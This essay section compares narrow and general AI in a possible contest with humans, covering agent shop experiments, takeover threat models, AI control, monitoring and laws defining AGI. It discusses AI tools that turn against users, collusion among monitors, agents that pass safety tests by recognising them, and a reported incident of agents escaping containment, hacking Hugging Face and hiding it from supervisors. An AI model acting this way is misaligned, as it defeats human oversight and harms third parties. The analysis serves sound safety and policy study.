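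Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the planner takes one action instead of another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

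Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. If a bad economy helps the opposition win an election and then continues, opposition victories will predict bad economies without causing them. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to measure how well AI distinguishes causing an outcome from merely predicting it. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

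Even if AI forecasts no more accurately than people, it has the advantage of costing less. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so nobody would ask a team to work through all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions. An AI could do so for a modest fee, which would help any planner compare options, including people who use the AI as an adviser.

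### Agents that run shops

Running a business requires an agent to carry out its plans as well as make them. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs tested this in *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which an AI agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the money over several simulated months.

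Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. A person finished with $844 in a single attempt. But Claude's worst run ended at $476, less than it had started with. Agents often failed after a small mistake, such as believing an order had arrived when it hadn't, and never recovered. These failures did not clearly coincide with the agent's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

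A harder version from late 2025 simulates a full year and includes suppliers who overcharge. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with an average final balance of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make about $63,000, mainly by choosing products well and bargaining for lower prices. The agents therefore missed most of the possible profit in ordinary buying and selling, which didn't require brilliant long-range planning. These scores predate the models of autumn 2026, which can finish much longer tasks by METR's measure.

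In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and did not take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15.

The shop did much better in a second phase, with newer models, better tools and another AI as its chief executive. The chief executive did little to impose discipline, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic found that procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more. That fits Barak and Edelman's view that AI is more useful for well-defined work than for leadership, though one shop with a weak AI manager is slight evidence about much stronger systems.

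Single long runs are also difficult for outsiders to judge. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan examine Google's May 2026 claim that a team of agents built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not define what counted as human intervention. Kapoor and Narayanan still accept the result as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

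Persistence of this kind is necessary for a long-term strategy, but it does not make the strategy good. In the shops, the agent also got quick feedback from each day's sales, which it would not get from a plan whose results come much later. None of these experiments lasted long enough to compare an AI with a person on such a plan.

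## Conflict between a general AI and humans who have narrow AI

Barak and Edelman think the contest would be between people assisted by short-term AI and a long-term AI, which may have short-term systems of its own. Stories about loss of control usually set an AI against people who have only their own abilities, which Barak and Edelman consider the wrong comparison because people will use every tool they have, including AI.

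### Two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. A person runs one, with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. If the engineers are equally good, the all-AI firm can gain an advantage only from its leadership, and they expect that advantage to be small.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay thought the human-led firm might even do better, because it would seem less dangerous and win trust more easily. Barak similarly said that people would accept an AI leader only if it were hugely better than a person. Kosoy replied that an AI might well be that much better, since evolution probably left people far from the limit of what is possible. She added that an AI could pose as a person or work through one, and that plenty of people would volunteer if it brought them money and status.

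Another reader doubted that the human-led firm would stay human-led, because a chief executive who approves whatever the AI advisers suggest has little control over the firm. Kapoor and Narayanan expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and think controlling AI will take up a growing share of people's work.

Chess gives some reason to doubt that humans with narrow AI could match a general AI. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. They can answer that AI should win at chess because it is a short-term task, unlike running a firm. But a conflict also includes many quick decisions, and a leader who insisted on making all of them would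 probably lose.

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could avoid this problem by choosing the strategy themselves and letting machines carry it out. He reasons that speed often matters for tactical actions, while quality matters more for strategy, and that a system able to make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest excellent options. This would work well if the system presented its options honestly and people could tell good ones from bad ones.

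### Two hypotheses about loss of control

Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build a "powerful" AI, meaning a single system that far outperforms today's people across many fields. They say that loss of control also requires two hypotheses to be true:

1. There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several important domains, AI will be powerful only if it has long-term goals.

Hypothesis 1 alone does not show that a hostile AI would win, because the AI would have to overpower future people, who will have short-term AI to help them. Under Hypothesis 2, that help would be too weak to matter. Any country or company that used only short-term AI would fall far behind, so people would have to rely on long-term systems or lose to them. Barak and Edelman find the case for Hypothesis 2 weak.

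If Hypothesis 2 were false, powerful short-term systems would be possible. People would not necessarily be safe, though, because somebody would still have to build these systems and install them in the right places before an attack.

Hypothesis 2 also sets a very high bar, since Barak and Edelman take it to mean that long-term AI would completely dominate other AI. A commenter on their essay pointed out that a mild advantage, such as one equivalent to 50% more computing power, might be enough for almost everyone to adopt long-term AI.

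Suppose a firm with long-term AI spends 20 on computing and 80 on everything else. A competitor with short-term AI has to spend 30 on computing to do the same work, so its total costs are 110 instead of 100. In an industry with profit margins of 5%, the competitor would have to switch to long-term AI or close. Long-term AI would then run most of this world even though Hypothesis 2 would be false in it.

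The commenter thought short-term AI could still become the norm if researchers, governments and the public agreed that long-term systems were more dangerous. That seems possible when long-term systems have only a small advantage, because a tax or a ban could cancel it. Agreement would be much harder between countries that do not trust each other.

Companies might also reach long-term AI without deciding to build it. If they always build systems with the longest horizon they can manage, and that horizon keeps growing, each new system is only slightly more long-term than the last. The commenter therefore suggested choosing a long-horizon task and trying to do it with systems trained over a shorter horizon. MONA is an attempt of this kind. It rewards each step separately during training, but its agents still carry out long plans.

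### The universality argument

Barak and Edelman give a further reason to think that people with tools can keep up. Some very simple machines become universal once they pass a certain threshold, meaning they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. One example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each follow a simple rule based on their neighbours. With the right rule and enough cells, it can imitate any computer. The resources of the whole system then limit what it can do, rather than the simplicity of each cell.

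Barak and Edelman suggest that humanity passed a similar threshold with language, and later added printing and the internet. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he could build on more earlier work, not because he was cleverer. By their figures, the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output and a trillion-fold increase in the distances people can measure, though human brains stayed much the same. Loss of control would require a second threshold, beyond which AI would be to people what people are to other animals, and they see no good reason to expect one.

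Kosoy answered that one universal computer can be vastly more efficient than another, which matters in a conflict because time is short. If people think 1,000 times more slowly than their opponent, they take almost three years to work out what the opponent works out in a day. She also thought AI could grow more easily than a human organisation, because people exchange information slowly and have limited trust in each other.

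Another commenter raised a strong objection to the historical evidence. Progress depends on both intelligence and other resources, such as books and instruments, but only the other resources have changed much in recorded history. We can therefore learn from the record what more resources can do for human minds, but almost nothing about what a much better mind could do with the same resources.

Barak replied that the comparison should be between whole systems. A person with ten times the memory and speed would certainly be more capable, but short-term AI can take over the tasks that need memory and speed. Kosoy accepted that the universality argument makes sense if a person plus short-term AI equals a scaled-up person, but she doubted that this was true of any short-term AI that people could easily specify.

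### Five premises

Barak and Edelman do not set out their case as a list, but it seems to need five premises:

1. People will have narrow AI as strong as the parts of the hostile AI.
2. Planning further ahead will add little to those parts.
3. People will be able to give their tools the right short-term goals.
4. People will be able to see what is happening where the contest takes place.
5. The tools will not turn against the people who use them.

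If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. This is a reason to examine each one, even if they all sound plausible. The 33% is not an estimate of people's chances, because the premises are connected and people might survive even if one is false.

### Equal tools and short plans

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has listed several "superpowers" that an AI might develop. Barak and Edelman point out that three of them (hacking, research and economic productivity) are the skills of engineers and scientists, so short-term AI could give them to people as well. Bostrom also lists an AI's ability to improve itself. If most improvement comes from more computing power, as Barak and Edelman suspect, a hostile AI would have to acquire hardware, which is harder to do unnoticed than rewriting its own code.

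They are sceptical about social manipulation, because great intelligence is of little help in persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. One reader objected that a person is better than another dog at getting the bone, since a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. Another pointed out that an argument can only persuade an audience able to follow it, which makes adults easier to persuade this way than dogs. If manipulation does work well, it will be hard to counter, because having a persuasive AI of their own would not be enough to protect people from it.

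Equally capable tools may also be less useful to people than to a hostile AI. A commenter noted that ChatGPT often fails to do exactly what its user wants. A long-term AI with similar abilities built in might avoid this problem because it would not have to explain the task to a separate tool. Models in 2026 follow instructions much better than ChatGPT did in 2022, so this disadvantage has probably shrunk, at least for tasks that people can describe clearly.

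It is still unsettled whether long plans add much, but a hostile AI could use short plans even if they don't. A reader suggested that it would rely on superior engineering, for example to break into computer networks and spread hidden copies of itself. But if people have equally good engineers, as in the example of the two firms, a short plan gives the AI no advantage beyond surprise. The second premise therefore gives no reason to think people are safe unless the first is also true.

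### What it means to prevent hacking

Discussing the third premise, Kosoy imagined people with short-term AI fighting a cyberwar against a long-term AI. Each important step might be a short-term task, but the people would still have to tell their systems what to achieve. She asked how they would define "to hack" or "to prevent from hacking".

Barak answered that hacking is fairly well specified. Security experts already catalogue, score and classify vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker do something the owner does not want. An AI could search for such a flaw and write code that exploits it, and anyone could check the result by running the code.

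This is a good definition of success for an attacker, but a defender needs to know that no such flaw remains. Barak and Edelman had hoped that AI would help people greatly extend formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program always meets a written specification. Kosoy conceded that hacking was an especially bad example for her case, but said that writing the specification for a realistic program would take a colossal effort. She added that the proof would cover only its assumed model of the computer, so an attacker could still exploit the hardware.

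In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in the way many processors predict which instruction will come next. Attackers could use it to extract secrets even from programs with no ordinary bugs, and a proof that such a program was secure would not have ruled out the attack if it assumed an idealised processor.

Barak replied that his argument did not depend on verification. Attackers and defenders both look for unknown flaws today, and he expected them to continue with better tools, without a decisive shift towards either side. Kosoy answered that even short-term goals can be hard to specify, and that this makes it harder for people to gain power through short-term AI. She said she had not been making a claim about the balance between attack and defence.

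Biology is a harder case for Barak. Kosoy asked how anyone would verify that measures against a biological attack were foolproof. Nobody has a specification of the human body or can test a defence against every possible germ. Defences also take time to make and distribute. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genome, but testing and approval took most of 2020. A better short-term AI might have saved a few days of design, but the months of testing would have remained.

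### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Better tools for finding software flaws protect people only if someone also fixes those flaws. Fixing a flaw can take longer than finding it, because a program's maintainers have to check each repair and its users have to install it.

An attacker needs only one opening. Suppose AI tools have found 5,000 flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of discovering and exploiting each one. The chance of getting in somewhere is

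1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

If maintainers fixed 90% of the flaws, the chance would still be about 39%. If the flaws are spread over many programs, the attacker might be unable to reach a particular target.

A company that controls its own software can probably install fixes quickly, so Barak may be right that better tools will help defenders as well as attackers. But when several organisations have to act, people with excellent tools may still lose to an attacker who needs nobody's approval.

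### Seeing where the contest takes place

Short-term AI is useful because people can judge its finished work, but an opponent has a strong reason to make that work hard to judge. Suppose a security system reports ten intrusions in one month and two in the next. If it detected a tenth of all intrusions in both months, the true number fell from 100 to 20. But if the intruders got better at hiding, there may still have been 100 intrusions in the second month, of which the system detected only 2%. People can't tell from the reports alone which of these happened.

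Developers who reward the system for reporting few intrusions could make the problem worse, because a system that misses intrusions would score as well as one that prevents them. They could test it with staged attacks, since they would then know the true number. Such tests help against known methods but provide little evidence about how the system would handle methods that only the hostile AI has discovered.

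The fourth premise is therefore fairly strong for networks that people own and monitor, but weak for forgotten computers, private conversations and other companies' systems. A hostile AI could act mainly where the premise is weak.

### Tools that change sides

Christiano doubted the fifth premise most. If AI becomes superhuman at short tasks, people will need AI to contain other AI. He feared that the systems defending people might help to disempower them. Society controls human criminals with the help of many people who want it to survive, but nearly all the work of containing AI would fall to systems that might not care whether society survives.

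Edelman, commenting as benedelman, asked whether this assumes that the defending systems have long-term goals that would lead them to cooperate with each other. If so, it depends on whether such goals can emerge from short-term training. But Christiano had also described a danger that does not require long-term goals. Many systems could each get a good score on their own task by undermining the people and programs that check their work. Even without a common plan, they would leave people unable to rely on AI evaluators.

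Drexler thinks collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, for instance by using a variety of systems. Several different monitors are safer than one. But if a company runs ten copies of the same model, a situation that causes one copy to act against the company may well cause the other nine to do the same.

Edelman's comparison of misaligned AI with shoddy accounting assumes that the harm falls on the companies that use it. Another commenter thought most of the harm would fall on society, as with carbon dioxide emissions, because each company would train away only the bad behaviour it can see and have no incentive to investigate further. Both views are probably right about some failures. Companies have good reason to stop an AI that steals from them, but much less reason to find out whether it would join a revolt years later.

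### Prevention, deterrence and bargaining

People restrain each other through good values, prevention (such as locks) and deterrence (such as prison). Barak and Edelman think AI safety research has concentrated on giving AI the right values because researchers expected prevention and deterrence to fail against a very powerful system. If people assisted by narrow AI can match such a system, both methods become useful again, and better prevention also protects against human criminals. Edelman added that coordination and the threat of mutual destruction could restrain a misaligned AI as long as it was not significantly more capable than its human-run adversaries.

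Deterrence works best when both sides know roughly who would win. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, examines this with a bargaining model of war, in which fighting destroys things both sides value. Suppose people and an AI dispute something worth 100, a war would cost each side 10, and both believe the AI has a 30% chance of winning. The AI expects 30 − 10 = 20 from war, and people expect 70 − 10 = 60. Both sides would therefore do better than war under any agreement that gives the AI between 20 and 40.

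Now suppose the AI puts its chance at 60% while people still put it at 30%. The AI will accept no less than 50 and people will offer no more than 40, so they fight, although a peaceful division would have left the two sides with more in total. Goldstein argues that such information failures are especially likely between people and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot easily see how an AI system reaches its decisions, and the two sides analyse information differently. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, illustrate how hard capabilities are to measure.

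Goldstein also expects commitment problems, in which a good agreement exists but neither side can rely on the other to keep it. For example, if the AI is growing stronger, people may fear that it will demand more next year, so equal strength today is not enough for lasting deterrence.

### Near-best ability in many fields

Some sceptics think a takeover is unlikely because one agent would have to be close to the best in too many fields. It might need to plan strategy, influence people, control machinery, break into computers, invent technology, do engineering, run large organisations and negotiate with other AI systems, and no person is near the top in all eight.

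The chance that an agent reaches the required level in all eight fields depends on how correlated the abilities are. If it had a one in 1,000 chance in each field and the chances were independent, its chance in all eight would be one in a trillion trillion. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, it would be one in 1,000.

Supporters of the takeover argument reply that AI abilities tend to rise together. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, whereas a person usually improves in only a few fields each year. One sceptic compared the AI's progress to that of a child growing from 10 to 20, who also improves at almost everything but must specialise as an adult. The sceptic still agreed that an unspecialised AI might eventually surpass even the most specialised people.

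After that concession, the argument is mainly about other AI systems. A hostile general AI would have to compete with specialised systems that people control, each of which might be better in its own field. The sceptics' case is then much like Barak and Edelman's, and it also depends on the tools being trustworthy. A hostile AI could use specialised systems too, so it might only need to coordinate them well.

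Failed takeover attempts would also help people, because they would reveal the AI's methods and governments could strengthen their defences before a more capable AI appeared. If defences improved faster than AI did, AI might never become capable enough to take over. This depends on people noticing the early attempts and responding to them, neither of which is certain.

### How the definition changes the answer

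Barak and Edelman's argument concerns tools that are narrow only in how far ahead their goals extend. The contest looks quite different if people's tools are narrow in another way.

| What makes the hostile AI general | What people's narrow tools can match | Where the hostile AI has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| It performs well in many domains | Each domain that has its own tool | Gaps between tools, and slow coordination |
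| It learns new domains quickly | Domains that developers prepared for | Any domain they did not expect |
| It pursues long-term goals | Any task that people can judge when it is finished | Strategies that take years to pay off |
| It acts in rich domains that people cannot observe | Work whose results people can check | Everything that nobody can check |

If narrow and general AI differ in breadth of performance, people could speed up a collection of narrow tools by letting an AI coordinate them, but the tools and coordinator would together form a general AI. This is the kind of system people were trying to do without, though this version would perhaps be easier to inspect.

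Tools that cannot learn leave people in a worse position. If a hostile AI masters a new form of attack in two days, and people need six weeks to build, test and install a tool against it, they are undefended in that domain for 40 days. The AI can then do the same in other domains. Collecting more tools in advance helps only if people guess correctly which ones they will need.

People do best against a general AI when their tools lack only long-term goals. Barak and Edelman describe this case, and their argument is fairly persuasive here if the tools stay loyal and people can specify what they want.

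If the hostile AI differs from people's narrow AI in its access to unobserved domains, better sensors and methods for reading an AI's internal knowledge would help people more than smarter tools would.

Anyone using Barak and Edelman's argument to reassure the public therefore cannot cite AlphaZero or protein-folding software as the kind of AI that would protect them. The argument depends on something more like a language model that can do almost any job but has no aims beyond its current job.

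### General ability from many services

Drexler's proposal, comprehensive AI services, is the most developed account of how narrow systems could jointly provide general ability. He treats AI as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task. One service develops new services, so the collection can learn to do anything a single general agent could, without any individual system needing goals beyond its own task.

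His example is translation. An AI translator would benefit from superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, because texts mention all of them. But its job is still to turn one text into another, and that job ends when the translation is finished. Broad knowledge does not have to lead to strategic behaviour. The translator is a good example of short-term AI because its goal is narrow, even though its knowledge is general.

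Drexler also separates development from use. A central process collects experience from many copies of a system, builds an improved version and tests it before release. The translator does not need to be able to redesign itself, and the development process does not need to act in the wider world.

He expects superintelligent services to be possible before superintelligent agents. People could then use the services to prepare strong defences unopposed, and the world would already be able to constrain a hostile agent that appeared later. This depends on the services coming first, because a capable hostile agent could otherwise interfere with the preparations.

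AI development since 2019 has partly followed Drexler's picture. Companies train models centrally and release fixed versions, and people use many of them for bounded tasks. But one language model now performs thousands of services, and developers have worked hard on agents that run for long periods, though Drexler thought such agents would offer little extra value. He acknowledged that the services could help someone build a dangerous agent or empower people with bad intentions, and that researchers needed to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services.

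### Losing control without an opponent

Services could also cause trouble without any hostile agent. Christiano describes a gradual loss of control in which human reasoning has less and less influence on society's direction. Developers find effective systems by trial and error, which works best for goals they can measure. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime and end up suppressing complaints. Investors who want to do good might have AI advisers that convince them they have succeeded. Organisations with measurable goals grow at the expense of others, until people can no longer correct the system as a whole.

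Richard Ngo read this as a story about narrow systems that do not plan, and he thought such systems would be too weak to cause what it describes. For instance, developers could not easily train a narrow system to extort people, because finding out whether a method leads to arrest might take months. Hiding crime from independent surveys would require a plan to defeat creative human opposition, which sounded to Ngo like the work of a general agent with bad goals. He also expected useful narrow AI, such as better search engines and tools for policymakers, to improve people's control over the future.

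Christiano replied that he had not meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. The systems he had in mind understand the world in detail, and only the people who select them proceed by trial and error. He accepted that AI would bring people large benefits, but he was concerned about people's relative influence, because systems that reason about the future would soon compete with people to steer it.

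Ngo said that someone could have written the same warning centuries ago about machines replacing human strength. Christiano saw an important difference, which is that physical power is about equally useful for any long-term goal, whereas automated reasoning may be much easier to apply to goals that people can measure.

Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about how well people could catch the problem. Developers need quick feedback to train a system, but they can use slower, much more thorough checks when deciding whether to keep using it. Ngo thought a system trained only on the quick feedback would not learn to fool the thorough checks. Christiano expected the gap between the feedback and the checks to be small. If training can cover tasks lasting from a second to a month, a factor of over two million, the step from a month to two years is only another factor of 24.

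By the end, Ngo was much more sympathetic to the argument and no longer fully endorsed his original criticism. The exchange did not refute his narrower point that systems which neither generalise nor plan are unlikely to take control of society. When he brought up Facebook's news feed, Christiano compared it to a toaster, which "steers" the world only towards more toast. Improving a news feed does not make it better at causing political division unless someone, or something in its training, directs it towards that.

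Humans with narrow AI would have little protection in the version of the scenario that Christiano defended, because no enemy attacks them and the tools they would use for defence are the ones that gradually take over their decisions.

### A confined AI that forestalls a general one

People might try to avoid the contest by using one very capable but confined AI before anyone builds a dangerous general one. Researchers call a step that would remove the danger a "pivotal act". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Bounded AI might be viable* says MIRI has mainly had this approach in mind since it failed to find a simple formal description of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. Developers would apply the principles of corrigibility as well as they could and keep the system limited enough for that to suffice. Ideally, it would reason extremely well in one narrow domain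 and poorly about general problems such as how to take over the world.

The confined AI would be narrow in breadth, like AlphaZero, though in a domain with far greater consequences. It would not have to win a long conflict, so people would need to trust it for only one task. It is difficult to find a task that is narrow enough to be safe but important enough to stop everyone else from building a general AI. Stopping them would involve politics, industry and computer networks in many countries, and people would have to do all of this work except for any technical invention the AI supplied.

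Kosoy's objection to Barak and Edelman also applies here. She doubted that any short-term AI that people could easily specify would give them the powers of a scaled-up human. A pivotal act would require more than that from a still narrower system. Her example of biological security shows how the specification could fail. People might ask for a defence against every engineered virus, receive a design that passes all their tests, and have no way to know what the tests left out.

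The most capable models of 2026 are also broad, because developers train them on text about almost everything. A confined system would therefore need a separate project, probably one that trains on data excluding most of what is known about people, as Kumar and Garrabrant proposed. That project would have to produce a decisive result before the much better-funded work on general models did.

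## Definitions that combine the criteria, and laws that use them

A government that wants to allow narrow AI and restrict general AI has to define the difference in law. The four criteria would lead to four quite different laws, as the five cases illustrate.

| Case | Breadth of performance | Ability to learn new domains | Goal horizon | Reach into unobserved domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Narrow | Narrow | Short | None |
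| Trajectory planner | Narrow | Narrow | Long | None |
| Language model answering one question | General | Mostly narrow | Short | Depends on the question and the reader |
| Automated trading system | Narrow | Narrow | Short | Considerable |
| Agent that runs a company | General | General, if it adapts without help | Long | Extensive |

By all four criteria, AlphaZero is narrow, and the company agent is general if it adapts without its engineers' help. The trajectory planner is general only by its goal horizon, and the trading system only by its reach into unobserved domains. The language model is general by breadth of performance and, for some questions and readers, also by reach. Ability to learn is the strictest criterion for these examples, since only the company agent meets it.

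A law based on goal horizon alone would therefore cover the software that plans a probe's route to Saturn, while a law that required any two of the four properties would cover only the company agent and, at most, some uses of the language model. This narrower coverage is the main attraction of combined definitions. But the table describes a language model in one limited use. With tools, a memory and a year to work, the same model might run the company, so a law also has to specify whether it applies to a model or to its uses.

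### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as a system that combines high degrees of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means acting independently, generality means handling many kinds of task and adapting to new ones, and intelligence means doing mental work well. He dislikes the phrase "human-level AI" because people's abilities vary so much. Full AGI matches or exceeds the best human experts on all three properties. He admits that no person meets this standard, and that it is closer to what a large group of experts could do together.

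Dropping any one property would make the definition much wider. Without autonomy, it would include a highly intelligent system that answers questions on any subject but does nothing else. Without generality, it would include a trading system that beats every human trader. Without intelligence, it would include the Claude model that ran Anthropic's office shop at a loss, since that model worked largely by itself and did several kinds of job, though not very well.

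Aguirre's "generality" includes both breadth of performance and ability to learn, and he counts flexible long-range planning as part of autonomy. His definition does not mention observation, but he uses a related idea, predictability, to separate narrow from general AI. Nobody can predict a top chess program's moves, but it will never do anything except play chess. Only its results are unpredictable, as with much ordinary software. A general-purpose system can also surprise its developers with the subjects it can handle and the kinds of things it does. For example, GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it acquired abilities they had not intended.

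This works well for a chess program and for GPT-4, but less well for systems between them. Aguirre lists chess programs as narrow and MuZero as general-purpose. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi, Go and a set of Atari games without being given their rules. But anyone who counts games as one domain would call it narrow.

Each of the three properties also comes in degrees, so a developer could keep a system just outside the definition. For example, a company might require an employee to approve each decision an agent makes. That formally lowers the agent's autonomy, but if the employee never rejects a decision, the agent is as independent as before.

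### Capability, planning and strategic awareness

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had a more specific purpose in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He wanted to describe the systems that might take power from people, and he requires three properties:

- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
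- Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system could achieve by gaining power over people and its surroundings.

If Carlsmith dropped advanced capability, his definition would include a mediocre agent that can predict that money and spare computers would help it but can't get them. Without agentic planning, it would include a model that can explain how to break into a power grid and what controlling it would be worth, but does so only when asked. Without strategic awareness, it would include an agent that plans and carries out months of chip design better than any engineer but whose model of the world contains only circuits.

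Carlsmith does not require breadth. A system that beats everyone only at hacking could qualify, though it would probably need broad knowledge to have strategic awareness. He also sets no minimum goal horizon, which seems wise given an incident described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. They tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. As far as anyone has reported, their only goal was to complete the assignment, so they count as short-term AI in Barak and Edelman's sense.

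### A ban on long-term planning agents

The best-known proposal to regulate AI by its planning horizon is *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024). Michael Cohen also worked on BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, and his co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer plan A over plan B when it expects A to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. They would ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, have governments strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require developers to report relevant work.

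Their reason is that an agent which maximises reward over a long period has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because people might otherwise interfere with its reward. They doubt that safety tests would reveal this, because an agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Testers could give the agent a real opportunity to escape, but then the test itself would be dangerous.

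Some arithmetic shows how little a passed test may be worth. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that an agent is dangerous, and a safe agent always passes. If a dangerous agent recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, the chance that an agent which has passed is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 19%

The test has hardly changed the figure, which would fall to about 2% if a dangerous agent passed only 10% of the time. The Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence for this argument. The safety exercise revealed dangerous behaviour, which suggests that tests can be informative, but it also harmed another company.

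Read literally, the definition covers plenty of ordinary software. The trajectory planner and a program that decides when to fell a forest both produce plans and rank them by how well they serve a distant goal. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting only "sufficiently capable" agents and the large resources needed to build them. That excludes the trajectory planner, but the law would then depend on a good measure of capability.

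Osogami (2025), in *Position*, argues that computational scale, the usual measure, suits agents poorly because much of their ability comes from computation they do while running. He proposes regulating agents by the extent of their autonomous operation, judged by the sequences of actions they take. A regulator could read those sequences from an agent's records without having to observe everything the agent changed in the world.

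Dividing a long plan into short tasks is a harder problem for the proposal. Suppose a law allows agents to plan at most a week ahead. A developer splits a year's project into 52 weekly tasks and gives each to a new agent, which reads its predecessor's notes. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and nobody checks the work, the chance that all 52 succeed is about one in 4.5 quadrillion. If a reliable checker rejects every failure and another agent retries the task, the project needs only about 104 attempts on average. Such chains are practical wherever mistakes can be detected quickly.

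Whether the law covers the chain depends on where the 52 tasks came from. If a program chose them to reach a goal at the end of the year, that program is a long-term planning agent and the definition covers it. If a person chose them, no algorithm has planned more than a week ahead, and the project resembles Drexler's services. Or perhaps nobody chose them, and each agent's notes influenced the next agent's aims until the chain had a direction no one intended. A definition limited to algorithms "designed" for long-term planning would probably miss this last kind of chain. It might also miss a long-term goal that emerged from short-term training, as Christiano feared. A rule based on action sequences could cover both cases, but only if the count does not restart with each agent.

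Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent". OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's requires a language model to direct its own process. A chain of 52 steps that a programmer fixed in advance could be an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

### General-purpose models in European law

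The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model by its breadth, as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the Act's introduction, a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data in the way language models usually are. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a simpler indicator, which is whether the model took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video.

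This definition rarely includes ordinary software by mistake, because the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess, transcribing speech or modelling the weather, even if their training exceeded the threshold. It is more likely to include small language models by mistake, but this matters less because the Act gives providers of most general-purpose models fairly light duties, such as documenting the model, respecting copyright and publishing a summary of the training data.

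Chaining tasks does not help a developer avoid the definition either, because a general model stays general whether it does one task or 52 in a row. But the definition also does not distinguish a model that answers one question from the same model running a company. Other parts of the Act regulate particular uses, such as choosing job applicants, so some of the model's work in running a company would face extra rules, though its ten-year strategy probably would not.

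Developers have heavier duties if their model poses "systemic risk", including testing it for dangers and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Under an annex, it must consider criteria including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. European officials can therefore weigh most of the properties in Aguirre's definition, although the legal category itself rests on breadth. The annex does not mention how far ahead a model plans.

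### Definitions in American bills

Legislators can use a vague definition if little depends on it. BillTrack50, a service that follows legislation, summarises a Senate bill of July 2025 that would have a committee study what AGI means for national defence. The bill attaches no criminal penalties to its definition of AGI, which is AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, in contrast to narrow AI built for specific domains.

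Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Its definition of superintelligence is close to Aguirre's AGI. A system qualifies only if it can operate by itself for long periods in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and could change itself in ways that escape human control.

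Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that meets either of two criteria. The first is the ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second is the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. "A broad range" is a much weaker requirement than Hawley's "most", and some language models may already meet it.

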